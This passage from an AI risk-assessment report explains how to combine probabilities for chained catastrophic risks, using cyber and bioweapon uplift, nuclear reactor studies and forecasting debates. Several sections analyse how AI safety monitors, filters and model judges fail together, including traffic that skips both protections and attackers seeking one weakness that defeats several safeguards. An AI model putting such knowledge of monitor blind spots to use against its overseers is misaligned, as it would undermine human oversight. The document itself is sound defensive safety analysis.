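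The cyber study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, so its results are conditional on access. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could currently reach most capabilities. An assessor who adds it should apply it only to the increase that AI causes, since attackers without access can still attack in the old way:

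risk = baseline + P(access) × (risk with AI − baseline)

Suppose a type of attack causes $10 million of expected damage a year without AI and $25 million with it, and 40% of attackers get access. The risk is $10 million + 0.4 × $15 million = $16 million a year. Multiplying the whole $25 million by 0.4 would give $10 million, as though the AI had made no difference.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on the type of access. They set it at 1 for public access and 2 for published weights. For access restricted to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, who are better at posing as legitimate users. These values are their guesses.

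### When one stage stays hard

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe six stages, from planning an attack to avoiding detection. The main barrier to planning is information, which language models are good at supplying. Later stages depend more on materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. The authors argue that even very large uplift at the informational stages may do little to raise the chance of completing the chain while the other stages remain very difficult. (Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task over what they could do without it.)

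An abstract chain of five stages shows when this is right. An attempt initially has a 50% chance of passing each of the first four stages and a 2% chance of passing the last, which is physical. The first stage involves only information.

| Change | Stages 1 to 4 | Stage 5 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% each | 2% | 1 in 800 |
| Stage 1 becomes certain | 100%, then 50% each | 2% | 1 in 400 |
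| All five stages rise by half | 75% each | 3% | about 1 in 105 |
| Stages 1 to 4 become certain | 100% each | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Only stage 5 becomes easier | 50% each | 20% | 1 in 80 |
| Stages 1 to 4 become certain and stage 5 becomes easier | 100% each | 20% | 1 in 5 |

Perfect help with stage 1 raises the chance of success by only an eighth of a percentage point. Even perfect help with the first four stages can't raise the probability of the whole chain above 2%. A modest improvement at all five stages raises the chance of success far more than perfect help at one, because the gains multiply. If each stage becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain becomes about 7.6 times as likely (1.5 to the fifth power).

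The argument is weaker when the assessor looks at proportions. Perfect help with stage 1 doubles the probability of the whole chain, however hard stage 5 is. If there are ten attempts a year and a success would kill 10,000 people, expected deaths rise from 125 a year to 250. "Changes little" therefore describes the probability of success fairly, but it may not describe the expected harm well. The effect on both is small only if the informational stage was already close to certain before the AI helped.

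Help at the early stages also matters more once the hard stage becomes easier. Suppose new equipment raises the chance of success at stage 5 from 2% to 20%. If the first four stages are still at 50% each, the chance of completing the chain rises by about one percentage point. If AI has already made those stages certain, it rises by 18 points. An assessor who judged each AI model while stage 5 was hard could have rated every one as adding little risk, yet each attempt would have a 20% chance of success once the equipment was available.

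Anterola and colleagues think the hard stages are starting to get easier, citing AI tools for biological design, automated laboratories and systems that guide people through practical work. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete path to a weapon. They conclude that the protection from hard stages is "a monitored, time-limited assumption", and that a steady rise in the estimates for those stages would be an important warning. An assessor who gives a low rating because of a hard stage should therefore also report the risk if that stage became easier. The ease of that stage is also the sort of foreseeable condition that developers should state under the EU Code.

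The paper also sketches a common threshold for the industry, though the estimates it needs do not exist yet. A model would cross the threshold if its help multiplied the chance of completing the chain by a set factor, such as two, with the uplift concentrated at the hard stages. The paper adds the second condition because models already score near the ceiling on some tests of the informational stages, so further gains there should make little difference. But a perfect test score does not guarantee that a person using the model will complete the stage. If people with the model still fail the stage half the time, better help could double the risk without counting towards the threshold.

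### How finely to split a scenario

The same scenario could be split into three stages or thirty. Murray and colleagues point out that narrow questions are easier to answer. An expert estimating the chance of a whole attack must hold many factors in mind at once, while the chance of breaking into one kind of network is more manageable. A detailed chain also shows which stage limits the attacker, and it is easier to connect to benchmarks, which usually test narrow abilities.

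But splitting also loses information. When experts estimate a broad step, they can allow for every method they know of. A detailed chain includes only the methods that its authors wrote down. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer the narrow questions, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out. The cost rises too, since every extra parameter needs several estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues suggest some rules for deciding when to stop:

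- Stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step directly.
- Leave out any step that the attack could succeed without.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already counts the same failures.
- Keep a step whole if there are records of how often it succeeds but little evidence about how.

Counting each failure only once matters most for a low rating. If each stage's estimate already allows for the chance that defenders detect the attacker, a separate "avoids detection" stage would count the same failures again. For that reason, the cyber study sets this stage to 100% in some of its scenarios.

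Splitting a step should not change its overall probability, so each part has to be more probable than the whole. If a step succeeds 50% of the time, two equally difficult parts must each succeed about 71% of the time. An expert who gave each part a plausible-sounding 60% would lower the step's probability to 36%.

A direct estimate of the whole chain can reveal problems with an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Anterola and colleagues give two figures for attacks on company networks, treat them as estimates of the same quantity, and leave the sevenfold gap between them as an open question. The first figure, 0.084, is the product of the probabilities of eight phases. The second, 0.60, comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed six out of ten simulated attacks on a corporate network from start to finish.

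The two figures may describe different things. The phase probabilities come from a ransomware scenario, while the simulation tests the takeover of a network. At least three of these probabilities match Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware attackers without AI, so AI itself could account for part of the gap. The simulation also uses a fixed way into the network, whereas the product includes a 60% chance of getting in, but removing that phase would raise the product only to 0.14. The measured rate comes from only ten trials, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 88%.

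The choice between the figures greatly changes the estimate for attacks on large companies, which is $12 billion with 0.60 and would be $1.7 billion with 0.084.

An assessor who can get both kinds of estimate should publish both and try to explain any gap. Comparing them can also reveal disagreements that the stage estimates hide. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they probably disagree about the chain itself. Some may think it leaves out a route, or that attackers would make many more attempts once the attack became profitable.

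Estimates for biological weapons are much harder to check against past attacks, because there are almost no modern cases of sophisticated ones. The number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm all have to come from judgement. Anterola and colleagues call the resulting numbers "structured expert priors" and do not calculate a total. Such estimates can still show where experts disagree, but extra decimal places would suggest a precision they don't have.

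### How errors grow with the number of stages

Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If an assessor underestimates the probability of each of five stages by 20%, the product is about a third of its true value (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A route with a true chance of 1 in 5,000 would be estimated at about 1 in 15,000. That would move it from "low" to "very low" on the invented rating scale, where "very low" means anything below 1 in 10,000.

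| Number of stages | Every stage 20% too low | Every stage 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 of the true value | 1.2 times the true value |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 12.8 |

The last row matches the 14 categories of attacker activity in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue from which the cyber study takes its steps. The study's scenarios use only the categories that apply.

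The table shows the case where all the errors run in the same direction. If they are independent and equally likely to run either way, they partly cancel. With five stages, each wrong by a factor of 1.25, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 when the directions are random, and by about three when they are all the same. A long chain is therefore least reliable when the same person or assumption influences every estimate.

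The simulation in the SaferAI procedure accounts for this by drawing every parameter in a given run from the same expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic throughout produces a pessimistic total. If it drew each parameter from a different expert, optimistic and pessimistic estimates would partly cancel out, and the final range would understate how much the experts disagree.

Shortcuts that have little effect at one stage can also compound across a chain. To save time, the cyber study did not assess how AI would affect steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. AI's effect on any one such step could raise the product by a factor of at most 1.18. But if a chain contained four steps at 85%, the study could miss almost a doubling of the risk.

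The stages with the largest ratio between their highest and lowest plausible probabilities deserve the most effort. A stage whose probability could be from 1% to 10% makes the result uncertain by a factor of ten, while one between 80% and 95% adds a factor of only 1.2. Better evidence about the first stage would improve the estimate far more than splitting the second into smaller parts.

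## Checking whether steps are linked and whether other routes exist

Even with good estimates for every stage, an assessor can understate a chained risk by treating linked steps as unrelated, leaving out other routes to the same harm, or quoting one year's risk for a danger that lasts longer. Nuclear engineers faced the same problems in the 1970s, and some of their methods carry over to AI. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

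### Linked steps

Two steps are independent if learning that one has happened would not change the estimate for the other. An assessor can multiply their overall probabilities only if they are independent. Suppose a model has a certain dangerous fault with probability 0.1, and a safety check has a 0.1 chance of missing a fault, averaged over all kinds of fault. Multiplying gives a 0.01 chance that the fault exists and the check misses it. But if the check misses this particular fault half the time, the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

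The two overall figures are compatible with any answer from 0, if the check always catches this fault, to 0.1, if it never does. There is often reason to expect a link, because the faults left in a finished model are the ones that earlier tests missed, and a later check of a similar kind will probably miss them too.

Assuming that protections fail independently can cause a larger error when there are more of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai also compare seven real techniques for making models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. They tentatively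 conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all. The analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure how strongly the failures are linked.

Measurements exist for a simpler kind of check, in which language models judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on roughly a third of the pairs. If the errors were independent, multiplying the nine error rates would give about 0.04 pairs in the whole set on which every model was wrong. In fact there were 51. Kohli converts the links into an effective number of independent judges:

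effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Several of the judges are now old models and the task was not a safety check, so the exact figures may not apply to a present-day monitor.

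Newer models have the same problem. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models could read their teammates in settings that included Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this alone made copies of one model fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as this shared difficulty explains, while two smaller models showed no further excess. Mixing different models removes the further excess but not the effect of shared difficulty. A developer that uses another company's model as a monitor should therefore expect some benefit, but much less than if the two models failed independently.

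Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The two results may be compatible, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question can be easy for people but hard for every model.

### Shared uncertainty

Steps can also be linked through the assessor's uncertainty, even if none of them affects the others. Suppose the three steps of an attack all depend on how capable a new model is. If it is very capable, each step has a 0.9 chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 0.1 chance. The assessor thinks the two cases equally likely, so the average for each step is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5³ = 0.125. The correct answer is the average of the two whole chains:

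(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = (0.729 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.365

The chain rule gives the same result if the assessor applies it properly. Success at the first step is evidence that the model is capable, which raises the estimate for the second step from 0.5 to 0.82. Success at both raises the estimate for the third to 0.89. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again 0.365. An assessor who estimates each step separately doesn't make these updates.

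The error grows with longer chains and wider uncertainty. With five steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.031, while the true value is 0.295. But if the three steps were all 0.6 or all 0.4, the error would hardly matter, because multiplying the averages would give 0.125 and the true value would be 0.14.

An assessor can test for this problem by looking for a single fact that would move several of the estimates in the same direction, such as the model's capability. In Anthropic's argument about misaligned models, another such fact is whether the models have strong covert capabilities. If the assessor finds one, they should calculate the whole chain for each possibility and then average the results.

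### Fault trees and event trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that nuclear engineers use to find links between steps and routes that have been missed. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and works forward, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. A chained risk is one path through an event tree. A fault tree for the same harm also shows the other routes to it, as separate inputs to an OR gate.

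Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks harmful requests and a monitor that checks the model's answers. Each misses 1% of what it examines, and these misses are independent. Both skip any traffic labeled as internal, and 1% of harmful requests carry that label by mistake. Each protection therefore fails on 1.99% of harmful requests. Multiplying 1.99% by itself gives an estimate that about 1 harmful request in 2,500 gets past both.

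The fault tree gives a higher estimate because the wrong label appears under both protections. Engineers look for the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the accident. Here, one is the wrong label alone, with a probability of 1%, and the other is a miss by both the filter and the monitor, which adds about 0.01%. The total is about 1 request in 99, or 25 times the first estimate. Improving the filter or the monitor would hardly change the total. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic shows that such mistakes happen.

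A simple chain can hide links of this kind. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose different outcomes would lead to different attack paths, which keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out attackers who change their plan halfway. Bayesian networks can represent these links. They are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it, and an assessor can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. But they need many conditional probabilities, which Jackson and colleagues note are hard for experts to estimate well.

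### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale application of both kinds of tree. It estimated the risk of a core melt, an accident that had never happened in a commercial reactor. The estimate was very low, and according to an article by the agency's historian, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's executive summary presented it with more confidence than the data could support.

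So many people criticized the study that the NRC set up an outside committee in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. One reason was how the study treated common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts meant to back each other up.

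One of their examples concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The study had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that each rod alone failed 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did, it would be 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The study treated these figures as bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹).

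The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, yet it reduced the result to a thousandth of the upper bound. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the study's figure. Where data are this scarce, the committee preferred to report only a lower and an upper bound, if the two were close enough together to be useful, and to use both in the rest of the calculation.

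The committee could partly check the study's estimate against experience. In 659 reactor-years, there had been one failure of the emergency shutdown system, found during a test at a reactor in Germany. From this, the committee calculated that the system would fail about 6 out of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate. The study was therefore too optimistic about this system, though by much less than the rod calculation might suggest.

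Not everyone agreed that the errors could be in either direction. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the committee's report with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the study was most likely pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

The NRC accepted the committee's findings and disowned the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which the study had named as important contributors to the risk. Interest in the method then revived. The trees had included important routes to an accident even though the exact probabilities were unreliable, and the same may be true of AI risk models.

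### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks. According to the NRC, the flame ignited a temporary foam seal where cables passed through a wall, and the fire spread to the cables. These carried power and control signals for both the safety systems and their backups. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the fire disabled all of the first reactor's emergency core cooling systems and most of the second's. The plant had broken the rules for keeping these cables apart, so one fire could reach systems that engineers had counted as separate.

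The Reactor Safety Study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. Its final version analyzed the Browns Ferry fire and put the chance of a core melt, given the fire, at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether this estimate was about right, because they thought the study had treated events with definite causes as random.

For example, the last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours because the compressed air supply they shared had run out. The study used a standard formula for random failures and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. By the same formula, a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of travelling 500 miles on the next. Knowing the cause of the failure was more useful than a probability calculated from its timing. The NRC later included the fire in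 its records of accident precursors, events that might have led to something worse.

The committee did not believe an analyst could list every link between systems. It recommended concentrating on the events that start common-cause failures, such as fires, earthquakes, sabotage and human error, because these are mostly known. Someone assessing an AI developer could similarly list what several protections all rely on, including traffic labels, administrator accounts and the model that runs the monitors, and ask what would happen if each failed.

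The comparison has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI. Links between safeguards are also more dangerous when someone is attacking the system. A fire reaches the place where cables run together only by chance, but an attacker can search for one weakness that defeats several safeguards. Failure rates from ordinary use may therefore understate how often safeguards fail together under attack.

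### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple model for common-cause failures. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables all its backups as well. If each of m identical parts fails with a small probability Q, then approximately:

P(all m parts fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ᵐ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that every protection fails independently. Suppose each protection fails 1% of the time and β is 10%. With two protections, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, nearly eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent.

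| Number of protections | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third protection reduces the risk by almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures. To get much below 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to remove the shared cause or add a protection that doesn't depend on it. The upper bound for the control rods was in effect a beta-factor model with β set at 1%.

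Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but AI developers have few such records. In Kohli's data, about 16% of an average judge's errors were on items that all nine judges got wrong, which gives a rough idea of how large β can be for one kind of check. With two protections that each fail 1% of the time, raising β from 1% to 30% raises the chance that both fail from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 330, so an assessor who has no evidence about β should give the result for several values. The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every part. Most nuclear assessments now use more detailed versions that allow some parts to survive.

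### Adding up the routes

A precondition limits only the routes that need it. If eight independent routes lead to the same harm and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. An assessor who rates the routes one at a time might call each very unlikely without noticing that the harm is much more likely than any single route. Lewis and colleagues made this point about public surprise at rare accidents, noting that when many rare events are possible, the chance that one of them happens can be fairly high.

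Adding the probabilities of the eight routes gives 8%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two routes succeed. The true figure can't be above the sum or below the probability of the most likely single route, no matter how the routes are linked, so here it lies between 1% and 8%. The sum is usually close enough when the probabilities are small and the routes have little in common.

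Adding the probabilities of separate routes to a harm can badly overstate the risk if the routes share an improbable precondition. Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals steal a model's weights, and a thief could then cause the same harm in either of two ways, each with a 60% chance of success. Each route has a 3% chance overall, so adding them gives 6%, which is more than the chance of the theft itself. If the two ways are independent once the theft has happened, the correct figure is 0.05 × (1 − 0.4²) = 4.2%. The assessor should count the theft once and then combine the chances of the harms that could follow.

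Adding still gives the correct expected harm if each success does separate damage. If each attack alone would kill 1,000 people and both together would kill 2,000, the expected number of deaths is 60, whether or not the attacks overlap.

Routes also overlap when the same attackers would choose between them. Suppose a group will attempt only one attack. Its best route has a 4% chance of success and its second-best has 3%. The risk is 4%, not the 7% you get by adding them. If the developer closes the best route, the group can switch to the other, and the risk falls only to 3%. An assessor who credited the developer with removing all four percentage points would overstate the benefit, which is one point.

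Routes that nobody has thought of are the hardest to count. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible for any set of trees to be mathematically complete. They argued that the important thing is to show with reasonable assurance that the omitted routes add little. Some members of the group concluded that unknown accident sequences might multiply the study's estimate by a small factor at most, partly because reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. One member doubted that anyone could be that confident about such a complex system.

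Frontier AI offers less reassurance of this kind because its record is shorter and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. It helps to trace paths both forward from a system's capabilities and backward from the harms, as a method by Wisakanto and colleagues does. Jackson and colleagues recommend building on that method. For example, asking how someone might get unfiltered help could have revealed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic, whereas asking how weights might be stolen would not have.

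### Risk over several years

A probability of theft is hard to interpret unless the period it covers is stated. If the chance of theft is 5% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. A rating based on one year may be right for a model that will soon be deleted, but too low for one whose weights will stay on the developer's servers for years.

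Some preconditions also stay met once they have been met. A developer can often fix a jailbreak, but it can't recover every copy of a stolen file. In the earlier example of stolen weights, the risk in the first year was 1 in 5,000, based on a 5% chance of theft and a 0.4% chance of a successful attack after a theft. Suppose the 0.4% applies in every year that a thief holds a copy. By the fifth year there is a 22.6% chance that a thief has one, so the risk in that year is about 1 in 1,100. In the sixth year it passes 1 in 1,000, and the rating on the invented scale changes from "low" to "moderate" although the model and its security haven't changed. The total risk over the first five years is about 0.28%, compared with the 0.10% an assessor would get by multiplying the first year's risk by five.

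The yearly chance of an attack may not stay constant. Once equally capable models are freely available, a stolen model adds less risk, perhaps almost none within a few years. But better laboratory equipment or software could make an old copy more dangerous. Anyone making a long-term estimate should state which of these changes they assume.

### Links that lower the risk

Positive links make it more likely that all the steps in one chain will happen, but less likely that at least one of several events will. Suppose the 5% yearly chance of theft is an average of two cases that the assessor thinks are equally likely. In one, the developer's security is weak and the chance of theft is 10% each year. In the other, security is so strong that theft is practically impossible. The chance of a theft within five years is then 20.5% instead of 22.6%. A few years without a theft would also be evidence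 that the security is strong.

One step can also make another less likely. The groups most able to steal a model's weights may be less interested than most in a mass-casualty attack, because many of them work for states that fear retaliation. Suppose that, out of 1,000 groups, 100 could steal the weights and 100 want to carry out such an attack. Multiplying those shares, which assumes the two traits are independent, gives ten groups with both. If only 2% of the capable groups want an attack, the actual number is two, so the estimate is five times too high. An assessor who claims such a link needs evidence about the groups, since a single exception, such as a well-funded cult, could account for most of the risk.

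A long chain also gives defenders more chances to learn and intervene. Lewis and colleagues describe an accident that needs three independent faults, each with a 1 in 100 chance. In 10,000 trials, engineers would expect to see each fault about 100 times, but the chance of an accident would be about 1%. They could study and correct the faults long before all three coincided. This works only if someone records the individual faults, and it helps much less if a common cause can produce all three at once.

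At Browns Ferry, the staff improvised to keep water in the reactor until they could repair the valves, at one point using a pump meant for another purpose. The committee credited human intervention with saving the reactor. It also thought that the study had overstated some risks by not counting people's ability to adapt, although it saw no way to quantify that ability.

Defenders' chances of intervening may also be linked across stages. If defenders have an independent 20% chance of noticing an attack at each of five stages, 33% of attacks escape notice. But suppose half the attackers use methods that the defenders can't detect, and the defenders have an independent 40% chance of noticing the others at each stage. The average chance of noticing an attack at the first stage is still 20%, but 54% of attacks escape notice, almost all of them by attackers using the undetectable methods.

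## Whether step-by-step estimates come out too low

Some writers on AI risk argue that multiplying the estimated probabilities of each step gives answers that are too low on almost any subject. If they are right, readers should distrust every low rating that depends on a long chain of preconditions, even if the assessor has checked for steps that affect each other's probability and for routes to harm that the chain leaves out. Others consider the method one of the better tools forecasters have.

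### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, described the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 post. Someone lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this can make almost anything look improbable, including events that go on to happen, and he gives three causes.

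The most important reason step-by-step estimates may come out too low is that people don't fully condition on the earlier stages. Even those who know they need conditional probabilities find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening. Someone who had watched four unlikely things happen would look for an explanation, and would then think differently about the fifth.

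One reader of the post gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Suppose an organisation has a 3% chance of freezing a body well and keeping it frozen for long enough. If that happened, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful. More people would then be working on revival, so the later stages would also be more likely to succeed than they look today.

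Step-by-step estimates can also come out too low because people prefer middling probabilities. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95%, the chain has a 60% chance of completion. An estimator who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each stage gets 11%. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages.

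The last cause of low estimates is leaving out other routes to the outcome, so that the product gives the probability of only one route. Analysts can use a fault tree to find a missing route, but not to check whether an expert who wrote 80% should have written 95%.

### Nate Silver's estimate for Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages, from the crowded early field to the party convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one. The product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's estimate was still only 12–13% in early January 2016. Trump won the nomination that year.

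When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%, which is roughly what stage probabilities of 90% and 80% would give. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the last two stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the early contests.

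Replacing Silver's 25% with the market's 74% would raise the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. Wang (2016) reports in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that Silver later suggested 10–12% would have been a reasonable starting estimate. A 70% probability at every stage would have given about 12%, so a moderate error at each stage is enough to explain the whole gap between 1.6% and Silver's later figure.

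The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The market price in March reflected the particular way Trump had won, including which rivals were left. A good estimate in August would have averaged over every way of passing the first four stages, including narrow wins against stronger opponents. The 74% is therefore evidence that 25% was too low, but does not measure by how much. The final result favours an estimate of 12% over one of 2% by only six to one. Yudkowsky also picked the example after the forecast had begun to fail. Silver had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates who did fade, and a similar estimate would have looked accurate for either of them.

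It is also unclear whether the multiplication caused the error. Wang, who also analyses election data, argues that clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time, and that Silver went beyond the data without building a real statistical model. If so, a single overall guess might have been just as wrong. But some of the evidence came only after August. *Did data journalism lose*, an article on the same site, says that Trump became recognisable as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

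### The case for multiplying

The chain rule is exact, so the three causes Yudkowsky gives are all mistakes in using it. Several people who replied to his post objected to the word "fallacy" for this reason. They thought the word would let readers dismiss an estimate just because it has many stages, without showing which number was wrong.

Yudkowsky called a cryonics estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had listed about 30 ways an attempt could fail. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going right. For example, his chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had considered other routes, such as reviving the body instead of scanning the brain, but gave that one less than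 a 0.1% chance. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier stages as vividly as if they had happened, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version.

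Kaufman still thinks the method is generally a good one. People have little to go on when they estimate a large, uncertain event all at once, and listing the steps makes them think about what has to go right. Businesses use the same approach to predict sales, estimating what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase. He says the results are much better than a single guess. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time".

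These examples are some evidence for the method, but a business can measure each step on thousands of customers and soon find out whether its prediction was right. The forecasters also learned the answers to their questions. An assessor of catastrophic AI risk gets almost no such feedback, so the method could work well for businesses and forecasters and still be biased here.

Agreement between forecasters can't show whether step-by-step estimates are too low either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that was asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system cited a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements" and gave a 7% chance. Another AI system gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. All three could be wrong in the same direction, and nobody will know the answer for years.

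A preference for middling probabilities lowers the estimate for a long chain of steps, but it can also make a risk look too high when many routes lead to the same harm. Suppose a harm has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If an assessor is reluctant to go below 10% and assigns that to every route, the estimate rises to about 65%.

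### Experiments on compound events

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge how likely combinations of events are. In the best-known experiment, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

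Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story more convincing even though it was less probable.

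Maya Bar-Hillel's 1973 experiment tested combinations whose probabilities the participants could have calculated. They chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw:

- A single draw of a red marble from a bag that was half red had a 50% chance.
- Seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red had a 48% chance.
- At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red had a 52% chance.

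Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, choosing the less likely bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the probability of one draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. As a result, they overestimate the chance that many likely things all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things happens.

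Estimates also depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler called this effect "unpacking" and explained it with support theory, which holds that people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind. A 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect in doctors who read about a patient with abdominal pain. When the list named two diagnoses, the doctors gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. When it named three more, the total for the same remaining possibilities was 69%.

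For a chained risk, the direction of the error depends on what the assessor judges as a whole and what they divide up:

| Way of making the estimate | Likely error in the risk |
|---|---|
| Judge one detailed scenario as a whole | Too high |
| Judge the chance of harm by any of many routes as a whole | Too low |
| List many ways an attack could fail, and add their probabilities | Too low |
| List many routes to the harm, and add their probabilities | Too high |

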